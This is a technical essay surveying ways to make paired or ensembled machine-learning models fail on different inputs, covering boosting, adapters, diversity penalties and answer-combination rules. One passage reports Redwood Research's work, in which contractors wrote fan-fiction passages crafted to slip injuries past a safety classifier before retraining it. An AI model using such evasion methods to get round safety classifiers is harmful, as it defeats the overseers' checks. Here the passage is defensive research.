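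Chen, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *LLMBoost*, applied boosting to a chain of language models. A language model writes a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a model can fail at particular tokens within an answer. The researchers first train a base model in the ordinary way. They then run it on the training data and record each position where its most probable token is wrong. The next model trains on the sum of two penalties:

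- At those positions only, a penalty that shrinks as the model rates the correct token more probable than the one its predecessor chose.
- At every position, the ordinary penalty for giving the correct token a low probability.

Like the successes in Schapire's mixture, the ordinary penalty keeps a model from doing well by learning to give low scores to whatever its predecessor scores highly. At each step of generation, the system adds the later models' scores for their highest-scoring tokens to the base model's scores and uses the totals to choose the next token.

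Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.9% and a maximum of 6.6% on tests of commonsense and arithmetic reasoning. They also prove that adding a model reduces the error if the new model corrects its predecessors well enough and has a suitable weight in the total. Schapire made the same sort of assumption, and training has to ensure that it holds.

LLMBoost's second model reads the first model's *hidden states*, the internal numbers from which the first model calculates its output, and combines them with its own. This helps it correct small errors, but it makes the second model a poor backup when an unusual input throws the first model's hidden states far off, because both models then work from the same bad numbers. An engineer who wants the second model to keep working when the first fails would probably do better to keep the two models separate.

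In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) trained five models at once, without treating any as the first. All five share one frozen language model, and each has its own *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that alters the shared model's behaviour. Each model attempts every problem once, and the group succeeds if at least one answer is right.

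In the simplest version of the training rule, an adapter gets credit only if it solves a problem that the other four all miss, so the adapters learn nothing from problems that two or more of them solve. The training therefore used a softer rule. If *m* of the five answers are right, the rule picks one of them at random and gives it a credit of 1 − *m*/5. An adapter that alone solves a problem gets 0.8. If four succeed, one of them gets 0.2, and if all five succeed or all five fail, no adapter gets credit.

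One test used four-by-four Sudoku puzzles with four of the 16 cells filled in. The baseline was a single adapter that had five tries at each puzzle and was trained to solve it within those five.

| | Right within five tries | Right on one try |
|---|---|---|
| **One adapter** | 74.2% | 40.9% |
| **One adapter with five times the rank** | 74.2% | – |
| **Five adapters, one try each** | 80.3% | 34.6% |

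An adapter's *rank* determines how many parameters it has, so the adapter in the middle row had as many as the five small ones combined. The extra parameters made no difference on Sudoku, but on a set of logic puzzles the larger adapter raised success within five tries from 90.6% to 92.5%. The five adapters reached 93.2%, so most of the gain on that task could have come from the extra parameters alone.

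The adapters did specialise. Of the Sudokus, 44% were solved by exactly one of the five adapters and only 6% by all five. But the share of puzzles that none of them solved fell by only about a quarter, from 25.8% to 19.7%, and each adapter became worse by itself. The group's 80.3% is an either-right rate, the share of puzzles that at least one adapter solved. A system can achieve that rate only if something can pick out the right answer, which is easy for Sudoku because a finished grid is easy to check. If nothing could check the answers, a user with one try would be better off with the single adapter.

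Mahajan and colleagues also trained five adapters separately, and these did worse on Sudoku than the five trained jointly. To keep the total amount of training equal, they trained each separate adapter for 2,000 steps, against 10,000 for the joint run. The result therefore doesn't show how five separate adapters would do with 10,000 steps each.

A doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), reports a less encouraging result. Yunis trained groups of small language models on simple stories. Each new model gave extra weight to the words that an earlier one had predicted badly, while still training on everything. Yunis averaged each group's predictions and tested them on an encyclopedia written in simple English. These groups had an average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, of 7.65 to 7.66. Groups whose models differed only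 in their random starting values scored 7.68, with a margin of about 0.02.

Concentrating on earlier mistakes was no better than training again with a new random start. Yunis suggests that the hardest examples may define much the same task as the full data, so training with extra weight on them produces much the same model. The test was severe because it used a different kind of text from the training data, and a test on more stories might have shown a gain. Still, the result is a reason not to credit the targeting whenever a second model helps. The fair comparison is with a second model that had the same training budget but no list of A's failures.

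### Getting enough failures

Modern models often fit their training data so well that they fail on hardly any of it. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on human-written solutions to 374 programming problems. Afterwards it solved 92.5% of those problems but only 25.8% of the test problems. That left only about 28 failures in the training set. Those 28 would also be an unrepresentative sample, since they are the problems the model could not learn even when it had the solution.

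In an extreme case, the first model makes almost no mistakes in training, so there is nothing to build a second model from. Yunis describes such a case, an artificial task in which every picture has two halves. One class pairs a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. Networks learn to read the digit and ignore the vehicle, so when Yunis swapped the digits, the first network was wrong nearly every time.

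Engineers can instead collect A's failures from held-out data, meaning labelled examples that A did not train on. If labels are too expensive to set many aside, engineers can divide the data into five parts, train five versions of A that each leave out a different part, and collect each version's failures on the part it did not train on. These versions differ slightly from the A in use, but their failures are much closer to its real failures than anything in its own training set. With either method, engineers need to test B on a separate set of A's failures, because B could have memorized the ones it trained on.

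Failures are harder to collect when A is good. If A fails on one input in a thousand, collecting 5,000 failures takes about five million labelled examples. Schapire ran into a theoretical form of this problem, because the procedure that builds B's mixture has to wait for A to fail. His first solution was to stop if A was already good enough. His second was to make A worse during training by reversing some of its answers at random, so that the wait is never too long. The final vote still uses the original A. Reversing answers speeds up the proof's algorithm, but it would not help an engineer find what A's rare failures have in common, because the added failures are random.

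The other way to get more failures is to write difficult inputs or generate variations on known failures. This can produce thousands of examples with little effort, but they don't follow the test distribution, so B may become good at handling the kinds of failure that people find easy to invent.

### Wrong labels and accidental cues

Selecting the questions that A fails also selects questions that are labelled wrongly. Suppose A gives the wrong answer to 100 of 10,000 yes/no questions, and the answer key is wrong, at random, on 200. The list of A's failures will then contain about 98 real mistakes and about 198 questions that A answered correctly but the key has wrong. About two thirds of the list is therefore errors in the key, and training on them teaches B to contradict correct answers. If A improves until it makes only ten mistakes, the proportion rises to about 95%.

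Boosting makes this worse by returning to the same examples. When a sensible model gives the correct answer for a mislabelled example, boosting counts it as an error and raises the example's weight, round after round. Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that even a low rate of random labelling errors can defeat a family of boosting methods that includes AdaBoost. On some simple tasks that these methods would learn perfectly from clean labels, the final vote is no better than a coin toss. *Boosting in the Presence of Noise* (2005) explains a related obstacle. A boosting method has to give its weak models a balanced mixture of "yes" and "no" examples. If true "yes" examples are rarer than labelling errors, most examples labelled "yes" are really "no", so selecting examples by their labels alone can't produce that mixture.

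These are worst cases, and the practical remedy takes little work. In the example, someone has to check only the 296 apparent failures by hand, not all 10,000 labels. Capping the weight of any one example is also sensible. Yunis tried a version of this, raising the weights of the worst-predicted words by a fixed amount so that a word that was impossible to predict would not count for more than one that was only difficult.

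Short lists of failures cause a different problem even if every label is right. Suppose A fails on 40 letters, and 30 of them are from one mailing, with a blue logo and a postcode ending in 7. B can get most of its training examples right by learning that a blue logo means the postcode ends in 7. That rule would be useless or harmful on the next year's post. Yunis raises this objection to methods that discard the examples earlier models got right, because each new model then has fewer examples to learn from and can fit more accidental patterns.

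Keeping A's successes in B's training set also protects against this. The successes will include other letters with blue logos, and most of those will not end in 7. Schapire's mixture, the faces in Viola and Jones's cascade and the ordinary penalty in LLMBoost all keep B learning the whole task while it concentrates on the failures.

### Retraining the first model instead

Engineers who have a good list of A's failures could use it to retrain A instead of training a second model. They would then have only one model to run and wouldn't have to choose between conflicting answers. The new A could also learn from the failures and the rest of the training data together.

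In the earlier test, A fails on 200 of 10,000 inputs, and B would get 110 of those right. Suppose retraining A fixes the same 110 but causes 30 new failures, leaving 120. To match this, the two-model system needs a good rule for choosing between answers. If the rule picks B on 90% of the inputs where only B is right, and also on 10% of the 210 inputs where only A is right, the system fails on 122 inputs. That is two more than the retrained A, and a worse rule would widen the gap.

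Just Train Twice, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2021, trains one model briefly, notes which training examples it gets wrong, and then trains another from scratch on the full data with those examples counted several times. The method was meant for groups of examples in which a usually reliable cue points to the wrong answer, such as photographs of water birds on land. Engineers discard the first model once it has produced the list, so the method shows that a list of failures can be useful even when the final system contains only one model.

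Amin and colleagues measured how much the list of failed problems helps when a language model trains further on its own failures. They trained Gemma 2 2B for five rounds on 7,000 school mathematics problems. In each round, it learned from its own correct answers and from extra answers by the original model, which had none of this training and a fixed limit of 56,000 attempts. The original model used all its attempts either on the problems that the model in training had just failed or on the same number of problems chosen at random.

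| | Mathematics, test accuracy | Programming, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra answers** | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| **Extra answers to random problems** | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| **Extra answers to failed problems** | 44.6% | 32.8% |

On mathematics, most of the gain came from having extra answers, and aiming them at the failures added 2.6 points. When the researchers made half of the extra answers wrong, that advantage fell to 1.2 points. On programming, with only 374 training problems, there was no advantage. Retraining on failures therefore does not reliably help either. The experiment did not include a second model, so it cannot show whether it is better to use the failures to retrain the first model or to train a second one.

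In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to reach very high reliability by retraining on failures. Filan interviewed the study's first author about the work in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction, and a failure was any continuation that injured a character who was not already hurt. A second model, a classifier, checked each continuation, and the system generated new ones until the classifier accepted one. Contractors then wrote passages that described injuries in ways the classifier missed. The team produced more by having GPT-3 paraphrase these passages, asked people to check the labels, and retrained the classifier on the results.

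Retraining made the classifier better at resisting the kinds of attack it had trained on, but made no measurable difference to its reliability on ordinary stories. Ziegler called the results a little disappointing, though he said the lack of improvement on ordinary stories was unsurprising in hindsight. The new examples came from people trying to fool the classifier, and ordinary stories seldom contain anything like them. A second model trained on the same passages would presumably have had the same problem. If the aim is to lower the failure rate on the test distribution, the failures used for training should come from that distribution.

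Viola and Jones made the most direct comparison. They trained a cascade of ten stages with 20 rules each, then trained a single face detector with 200 rules on all the examples used in any of the stages. The two were about equally accurate, though the cascade ran almost ten times as fast. Splitting the work among several models therefore did not improve accuracy when one model could learn from the same failures. But Viola and Jones point out that without the cascade, it would have been hard to choose which non-faces to train the single detector on.

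In the Sudoku experiment, by contrast, one adapter with five times the rank, trained for the same goal, did not do as well as five small ones. The reason seems to be that only one of the five adapters had to find the right answer, while the single detector and the cascade each had to produce one decision per window. Several specialised models can beat a single larger one when the system can check whether an answer is right. The evidence gives no reason to expect this when the system has to give one answer without checking it, and in that case retraining A is the simpler thing to try first.

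Some engineers can't retrain A, because another company owns it or because they have only its outputs. Others may not want to, because a retrained model is a new model, and 4,600 successful tests of the old one don't carry over to it. If either model can trigger a safe state, as at Sizewell B, the evidence from testing A still holds after B is added, since B can't stop A from shutting the reactor down. If the system instead chooses between the two models' answers, B can overrule A when A is right, so the combination needs new tests.

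Engineers can both retrain A on its known failures and train B on the failures the retrained A makes on fresh held-out data. B's complementary rate will probably be worse than it would have been against the old A, because impossible inputs make up more of the remaining failures, but the whole system may still fail less often.

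## Other ways to make two models fail on different inputs

Engineers who can't collect enough of A's failures can make B different from A in some other way and hope it fails on different inputs. The table orders these options by how much the two models still share.

| What changes | What A and B still share |
|---|---|
| **Another run of the same model** | Everything except the random choices made while answering |
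| **Another random seed** | Training data, architecture and training method |
| **Other training data** | Architecture and training method |
| **Another architecture or developer** | Often much of the training data, and the input |
| **Another kind of input or sensor** | The task, and often the conditions that cause trouble |
| **A person** | The task, and any information that both receive |

Each step down removes a possible cause of both models failing on the same inputs. They may still do so, and a model that differs more is often weaker.

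### Running the same model again

If a language model is run again on the same input, it will probably avoid a random error, but it will usually repeat an error that comes from something false it has learned.

Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart in *MortarBench*, using 47 questions that a mortgage officer might ask about an applicant's bank statements and loan application. For each question and correct answer, they generated two different sets of documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on the second set 76.0% of the time when it had been wrong on the first, and 7.1% of the time when it had been right. An error on the second set was thus 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first. This ratio would be 1 if the errors were independent, and it ranged from 3.0 to 6.8 for the six other models.

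Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs. The ratio alone doesn't establish this, because it would also be above 1 for a model that only slips but does so more often on some questions than on others. For example, a model that slips on 40% of attempts at half of the questions and never on the rest has a ratio of 2.7.

The 76% figure is better evidence. Suppose each question has its own fixed probability of error, as each letter does in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Then 76% is the average of that probability over Gemini's errors, and more than half of the errors must be on questions it usually gets wrong. Some of the errors also look like false beliefs. In one, Gemini treated every wire transfer as international, which could cause errors in any set of documents that includes a domestic one.

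Taking a majority vote over several runs removes most random errors but not consistent ones. If a model errs at random on 10% of attempts at every yes/no question, a vote among five runs is wrong less than 1% of the time. If it is instead always wrong on the same 10% of questions, the vote is wrong on those questions too, however many runs there are. Voting makes things worse on questions the model usually gets wrong. If it gets a question wrong 76% of the time, a vote among five runs is wrong 91% of the time.

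### Training again with a new random seed

The *random seed* determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks that usually differ only in their seeds.

Changing the seed makes networks learn somewhat different features. Yunis trained a group of small image networks and a single network four times as wide, then tested how well a simple classifier could use their internal features to sort pictures into 100 new categories. The classifier reached 29.8% accuracy with the group's features and 25.1% with the wide network's.

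But networks with different seeds can still rely on the same cue. In the artificial task with digits and vehicles, training several networks still produces networks that ignore the vehicle. Yunis therefore identified the directions in each trained network's weights that had the largest effect and prevented the next network from using them. After enough rounds, the networks relied on the vehicle so heavily that swapping the vehicles made them wrong more than 60% of the time.

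The method did not carry over to larger image networks. Their features gave 30.4% accuracy on the new categories, about the same as changing only the random seed. Yunis suspects that the later networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form.

### Penalising agreement

Another approach is to reward models for disagreeing while they train. The classic version is *negative correlation learning*, which Liu and Yao introduced in 1999 for models that predict a number, such as the weight of a parcel. Training adjusts the models to reduce a quantity called the *loss*. Apart from the scale of β, the loss in negative correlation learning is equivalent to

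**loss = average of (fⱼ − y)² − β × average of (fⱼ − f̄)²**

Here fⱼ is the prediction of model j, f̄ is the average of all the predictions, and y is the true value. The first term penalises each model's error. The second rewards each model for predicting far from the average, and β sets the size of that reward. The second term doesn't include y, so it rewards distance from the average equally whether the prediction moves closer to y or further from it.

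If β is 0, the models train independently. If β is 1, the loss reduces to (f̄ − y)², the squared error of the group's average, which is the output the system will use. Training then treats the group as one large model.

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) explains why training the models jointly goes wrong. Suppose a parcel weighs 10 kg and two models both predict 11 kg. Each has a squared error of 1 and the models don't disagree, so the loss is 1. Now suppose one prediction falls to 8 kg and the other rises to 14 kg.

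| | Both predict 11 kg | One predicts 8 kg, the other 14 kg |
|---|---|---|
| **Average squared error** | 1 | 10 |
| **Disagreement** | 0 | 9 |
| **Loss if β = 0** | 1 | 10 |
| **Loss if β = 1** | 1 | 1 |
| **Loss if β = 1.1** | 1 | 0.1 |

With β at 1, the two pairs have the same loss, although both models in the second pair are worse. With β above 1, the second pair has a lower loss, and pushing the predictions further apart reduces the loss without limit. Jeffares and colleagues use the term *learner collusion* for this behavior, in which the models shift their predictions in opposite directions and the shifts cancel in the average.

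They found signs of it in four tabular datasets. When β was 1, a constant offset in each model's predictions typically accounted for about half of the disagreement. Removing some of the models at random also sharply increased the group's error, because the remaining models' offsets no longer cancelled out. Such a model would make a poor backup, since its predictions are only useful when combined with the others'.

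Joint training also did worse than independent training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Across eight architectures, groups trained jointly with β at 1 were 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate. Accuracy usually fell only as β approached 1, so these results don't rule out a milder penalty.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 groups of image classifiers, using four kinds of penalty at various strengths to encourage or discourage disagreement. Among 86 groups of small networks, encouraging disagreement improved 73%. Among 134 groups of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest reward for disagreement reduced a group's accuracy from 71.49% to 70.16%.

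Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large networks are already right, and confident, about most inputs. On those inputs, they can disagree more only if at least one becomes less confident in the right answer or switches to a wrong one. Designing a reward that affected only the errors would require knowing in advance where the errors will be. In the experiments, an ordinary group already correctly classified most of the pictures on which the reward increased disagreement the most. Small networks make more mistakes, so they have more to gain from disagreeing.

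These studies measured the accuracy of averaged predictions, so they don't show how often all the models in a group failed on the same input. A penalty on agreement could in principle make such shared failures less frequent while making the averaged predictions less accurate.

Later research has not made the method work for language models. Yunis trained small language models one after another, instead of jointly, to avoid collusion, and rewarded each new model for differing from an earlier one. Three versions of the reward gave average prediction errors of 7.66 to 7.69 on unfamiliar text, compared with 7.68 for models that differed only in their random seeds. Yunis also objects that the reward encourages disagreement even when the earlier model is right.

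A different penalty, on similarity between the networks' internal features, did help with images, raising accuracy on the 100 new categories from 29.8% to 35.7%. The same idea failed with language models. Their internal features became less similar but their behaviour stayed much the same, so models that differ internally can still make the same mistakes.

### Changing the training data

The traditional way to give models different data is *bagging*, which trains each model on its own random sample of the full set. Each sample is as large as the full set but can contain repeats, so it leaves out about 37% of the distinct examples on average. Bagging works well for decision trees, which are simple models built from a series of yes/no tests, but Jeffares and colleagues cite earlier research that found it ineffective for deep ensembles. Missing a third of the data probably hurts each large network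 more than the differences between networks help the ensemble.

Data from a new source is more promising, because B can gain examples without A losing any. A sorting office that handles a lot of foreign mail could supply B with thousands of examples of a kind that is rare in A's training data. Abe and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to make groups of networks more diverse and found significant gains only for small networks or where the researchers had used additional data.

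### Choosing another architecture or developer

Engineers can also pair A with a model of a different design. Abe and colleagues assembled over a thousand groups of four image classifiers with different architectures or training methods. At the same average accuracy, these mixed groups generally did slightly better than groups of four copies of one design trained with different seeds.

With language models, engineers often can't see the design or the training data, so they may simply buy B from another company. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that this changes less than it seems to. Ghanem is concerned with AI models that write software and others that check it, and lists six things they can share:

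- training data
- a common ancestor, such as the same base model
- the training procedure and the vendor's own practices
- the surrounding tools and instructions
- the method of checking
- the standard against which they check

Getting the second model from a different vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the base model. The two vendors may still have trained on much of the same public text or adapted the same base model, and a buyer can rarely find out. If the buyer gives both models the same instructions and search tool, a fault in the instructions or the tool can affect both models.

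Vendor names are still somewhat useful for choosing a pair of models, since Turkmen and colleagues found that failures are less correlated between model families than within them. But models from different families still share many failures, and you can't tell from vendor names which cross-vendor pair is better.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* looked for a better indicator in the models' ordinary writing. The researchers collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then used a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, to compare the models' answers:

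**distance = (compressed size of both together − smaller compressed size) / larger compressed size**

Suppose two answers each compress to 600 bytes. If they compress to 1,100 bytes together, they share few patterns and the distance is 0.83. If they compress to 700 bytes together, the distance is 0.17.

This distance also depends on how often each model uses particular characters, which is weak evidence of how it produces text. To correct for that, the researchers shuffled each answer, which preserves the character counts but destroys the order, and measured the distances again. They kept only the part of the original distance that the new distances did not predict. The correction matters because without it, pairs with larger distances shared slightly *more* wrong answers.

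The researchers then gave the same models questions from ten sets of benchmarks and calculated how much more often than chance each of the 703 possible pairs gave the same wrong answer. Pairs with larger corrected distances tended to share fewer wrong answers. After accounting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten sets. Shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the closest fifth of pairs to 0.086 among the most distant fifth, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

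This signal is real but weak, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation that remains after those adjustments. Even the most distant pairs shared more wrong answers than would be expected by chance. The study observed existing models and did not test whether pairing distant ones makes a system more reliable. An engineer with no labelled test inputs could use the measure to shortlist candidates for the second model.

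### Using another input or sensor

Models that receive the same input share its defects. If rain has washed out the postcode on a letter, no model that sees only the postcode can read it, however it is trained. A second model that reads the town and street might be able to work out the postcode from those.

The benefit depends on what damages the inputs. A smudge over the postcode may leave the town legible, but soaking the envelope may make both unreadable. Two cameras help if one of them fails, but they give little protection against rain on the letter itself.

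Engineers can also split an existing input. In the task with digits and vehicles, they could cover the digits so that B has to learn the vehicles. This takes no special training method, but they have to know which cue A relies on. Yunis notes that engineers can design such a fix for a particular set of pictures, but that it's unclear how to do so for a task as general as predicting text.

Checking with a different method can have a similar effect. Ghanem points out that conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs don't share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover. But if the written specification is wrong, every tool that checks against it will accept the same mistake.

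### Asking a person

People differ from models in how they learn and often in what they know about a case. Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, compared people with models using records of 145 completed software projects. Each record included the project's actual effort and a person's estimate of it. The researchers trained three kinds of statistical model, none of them a language model, to predict the effort.

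The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.92 with one another, but only 0.31 to 0.34 with the person's errors. Part of this gap is probably because all three models used only a measure of each project's size, while the person may have known much more about the project. In three other collections of projects, where the models had more information, the average correlation between their errors was 0.70 to 0.85. Those collections included no human estimates, so the comparison between people and models is based on one set of projects.

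Despite the low correlation, combining the models' estimates with the person's did not improve accuracy. The person's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.27. When Ihsine and Ihsine averaged them equally with the three models' estimates, the typical error rose to a factor of about 1.58, because the models were much less accurate. A rule that learned how to weight each source gave the person 90% of the weight and still did slightly worse than the person alone.

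Ghanem warns that a person's judgement also stops being independent of the machine's answer if they see that answer before forming their own view. A clerk who checks postcodes should therefore read the letter before seeing A's answer.

### The price of difference

Image classifiers show the same trade-off between difference and accuracy. The best of the mixed groups that Abe and colleagues assembled contained the most accurate networks, even though those networks gave nearly identical predictions. Using stronger networks improved a group far more than using more varied ones. For decision trees, by contrast, the most varied groups did best.

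Whether a weaker B that differs more from A is worth having depends on how the system uses it. In the opening test on 10,000 inputs, the specialist fails on 1,000 inputs and the ordinary B on 300, but the specialist fails on far fewer of the inputs that A gets wrong. Suppose that when exactly one model is right, the system picks the right answer 90% of the time.

| | Ordinary B | Specialist B |
|---|---|---|
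| **Both models fail** | 90 | 10 |
| **Exactly one model is right** | 320 | 1,180 |
| **System picks the wrong one** | 32 | 118 |
| **System failures** | 122 | 128 |

The specialist cuts the joint failure rate to a ninth of the rate with the ordinary B, but the system fails slightly more often because the specialist gets many inputs wrong that A gets right. If the system could always recognise the right answer, it would fail only when both models fail, and the specialist would be much better than the ordinary B.

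## Choosing an answer when the two models disagree

A second model that reverses A's yes/no answers is right whenever A is wrong, but it is useless because its answers add no information to A's. Succeeding where A fails is useful only if the system can recognise A's failures or recognise a right answer.

The *either-right rate* is the share of inputs on which at least one model is right. The *gap* is this rate minus the share that the whole system gets right. In the opening test on 10,000 inputs, the either-right rate is 99.1%, and a system that always uses A gets 98% right, so its gap is 1.1 points. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) point out in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* that the gap for the best single model is exactly the probability that this model fails and another succeeds. In the test, those cases are the 110 inputs that only B gets right.

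In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) calculate how accurately a system must choose between two models' answers for the second model to help. The choice matters only on the 320 inputs where exactly one model is right. Always choosing A is correct on 210 of those (66%), so a rule that chooses correctly less often does worse than A alone. With the specialist B, this threshold rises to 84%.

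Luck can inflate the measured gap between the best single model and the best model picked for each problem. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained five copies of one model on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed, and had each copy try 240 test problems 16 times. They counted a problem as covered if a copy was right on at least 10% of its tries. Picking the best copy for each problem after the fact seemed to raise coverage by 11.3 percentage points over the best single copy. Yet when they shuffled the results among the copies at random, which erases any real specialisation, the gap still averaged 9.6 points, so most of it came from picking whichever copy had been lucky. But luck explained little of the gap in *The Routing Plateau*, where Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran nine different models ten times per question and took each one's majority result. About 93% of the gap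 remained.

### The combination rules

| Rule | What it uses | Decision | The system fails when | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act only if both agree** | Both answers | Deliver the shared answer, otherwise refuse | Both give the same wrong answer | Tasks where refusing is acceptable |
| **Alarm if either does** | Two yes/no signals | Raise the alarm on one signal | Both miss a danger, or either flags a harmless input | Tasks with a safe action |
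| **Majority vote** | Three or more answers | Deliver the most common one | A wrong answer gets the most votes | Short answers that either match or don't |
| **Averaged probabilities** | Each model's probability for every answer | Deliver the answer with the highest average | A wrong answer has the highest average | A fixed list of possible answers |
| **Learned switch** | Usually the input alone | Use the model most likely to be right | It picks a model that is wrong | Tasks with many labelled examples |
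| **Review** | The input and A's answer | Accept, reject or correct | B passes a mistake or spoils a right answer | Long outputs, such as reports and code |
| **Outside check** | The answers and a test | Deliver an answer that passes | A wrong answer passes, or nothing right does | Programs, proofs and puzzles |

Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on the application, and evaluators have to decide this before comparing the rules. When a postcode reader refuses to answer, a clerk can read the letter instead, which takes only a little time, but a flight control system must always give an answer.

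### Alarms and refusals

Take two detectors that each miss 2% of dangerous inputs and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones.

| | One detector | Either may raise the alarm | Both must raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous inputs missed** | 2% | 0% to 2% (0.04% if independent) | 2% to 4% (3.96% if independent) |
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | 1% | 1% to 2% (1.99% if independent) | 0% to 1% (0.01% if independent) |

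If either detector can raise the alarm, the pair misses a danger only when both detectors miss it, so the miss rate is at most 2%. The pair also raises every false alarm that either detector raises, so the total depends on how many they share. In the worst case, the detectors miss the same dangers but flag different harmless inputs, and the pair still misses 2% while raising twice as many false alarms as either detector alone.

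When danger is rare, a second detector can add far more false alarms than it prevents misses, which is hard to see from percentages alone. Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs are dangerous, and the first detector misses 20 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms. A second detector can prevent at most those 20 misses, and it might add another 9,990 false alarms. Those extra alarms could be well worth accepting at a nuclear plant but absurd in a spam filter.

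Acting only on agreement also trades one cost for another. In the opening test, the system refuses all 320 inputs where only one model is right. On the 90 inputs where both are wrong, it delivers an error only if both give the *same* wrong answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, writes this for M models as

**undetected failures = joint failure rate × sᴹ**

where s is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. In a yes/no task s is 1, so all 90 get through. If s is 0.7, about 44 do. The system then delivers 44 errors instead of A's 200 and refuses about 3.7% of inputs. Among the refused inputs are 210 that A had right.

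Liu measured this trade-off with four language models from different developers. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, all four agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. Requiring only three to agree raised the share answered to 94% and lowered accuracy to 98.5%. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. Liu's figures imply that the four agreed on about 26 of the 198 questions and were wrong on six of those. The models shared conventions, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. A stricter threshold can't filter out these errors, because all four models already agree.

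When two models disagree, a system can also call more models instead of refusing to answer. Liu ran two models on every MATH-500 problem and called two others only when the first two disagreed. This matched the accuracy of running all four, with an average of 2.2 calls per problem. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses how improbable A's answer is under B to decide when to abstain, which is a finer signal than whether the two answers match.

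### Voting and averaging

A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two models because it always ends in a tie. With more models, a vote can produce a majority, and their errors might cancel out.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026).

| | Right |
|---|---|
| **Average of the 15 models** | 74.6% |
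| **Majority vote of all 15** | 84.3% |
| **Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro)** | 90.5% |
| **At least one model right** | 98.4% |

The vote did much better than a typical member but worse than each of the top four. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose six models are right and nine are wrong. The right answer wins if the nine split evenly over the three wrong options, since each option gets only three votes. But if eight of them pick the same wrong option, that option wins by eight votes to six.

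Giving equal votes to models of unequal strength hurt accuracy here too. The two weakest models were right on less than 60% of questions, but each one's vote counted as much as Gemini's. A vote among only the top four might have been more accurate.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer and that no unsupervised rule recovers it. I doubt that an either-right rate of 98.4% shows the group knows. Each question had four options, and 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. With many models and few options, the either-right rate is close to 100% even if every model is guessing, so part of the gap is due to chance and could not be recovered.

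Voting works better in competition maths, because there are many possible wrong answers and they seldom match. Liu took twelve answers by one model to each of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and compared ways of choosing among them. The model's most common answer was right on 36.7% of problems. Having a model score the twelve candidates did worse, at 30%. Picking the answer favoured by a panel of separate models reached 56.7%, the highest score possible, since the remaining problems had no right answer among the twelve. Thirty problems is a small sample, but the panel beat the self-scoring model on all seven of Liu's benchmarks. The difference on the 2025 AIME was not statistically significant. Liu notes that a vote does not beat the strongest member when some members are much stronger than others, as they were on Colombian law.

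Voting among repeated answers from a single model stops helping sooner. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama model's majority answer on maths problems stays right about 43% of the time as it makes more attempts, while the chance that at least one attempt is right climbs to 98%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found many such problems, where the right answer turns up too rarely to win a vote.

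Averaging probabilities lets a confident model outweigh an unsure one. If A gives a digit a 60% chance of being a 7 and 40% of being a 1, while B gives 10% and 90%, the average favours 1 by 65% to 35%. Averaging works with only two models, but their probabilities have to be comparable. If B assigns 90% to its answer even when that answer is no better than a guess, it will outweigh correct answers that A gives with lower probability.

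### A learned switch

A switch selects which model to run based on the input. Shihab and colleagues compared switches with several other rules, using eight small language models from six families.

| | Science | Sentence completion | Arithmetic | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best single model** | 87.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| **Most common answer** | 85.0% | 62.0% | 63.5% | 54.0% |
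| **Most confident model** | 86.0% | 64.0% | 54.5% | 58.0% |
| **Most confident, after calibration** | 87.7% | 67.3% | 58.5% | 60.7% |
| **Checker that reads the answers** | 89.3% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 60.7% |
| **Best learned switch** | 88.7% | 68.3% | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| **At least one model right** | 97.0% | 93.7% | 86.0% | 91.3% |

The best switch beat the best single model on every task, but by only 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap. With 200 to 300 questions per task, the true gain could be zero. Guessing inflates the gap here as well, since at least one of eight random guessers would be right on 90% of four-option questions. But the gap was still 20 points on the arithmetic questions, which had no options to guess from.

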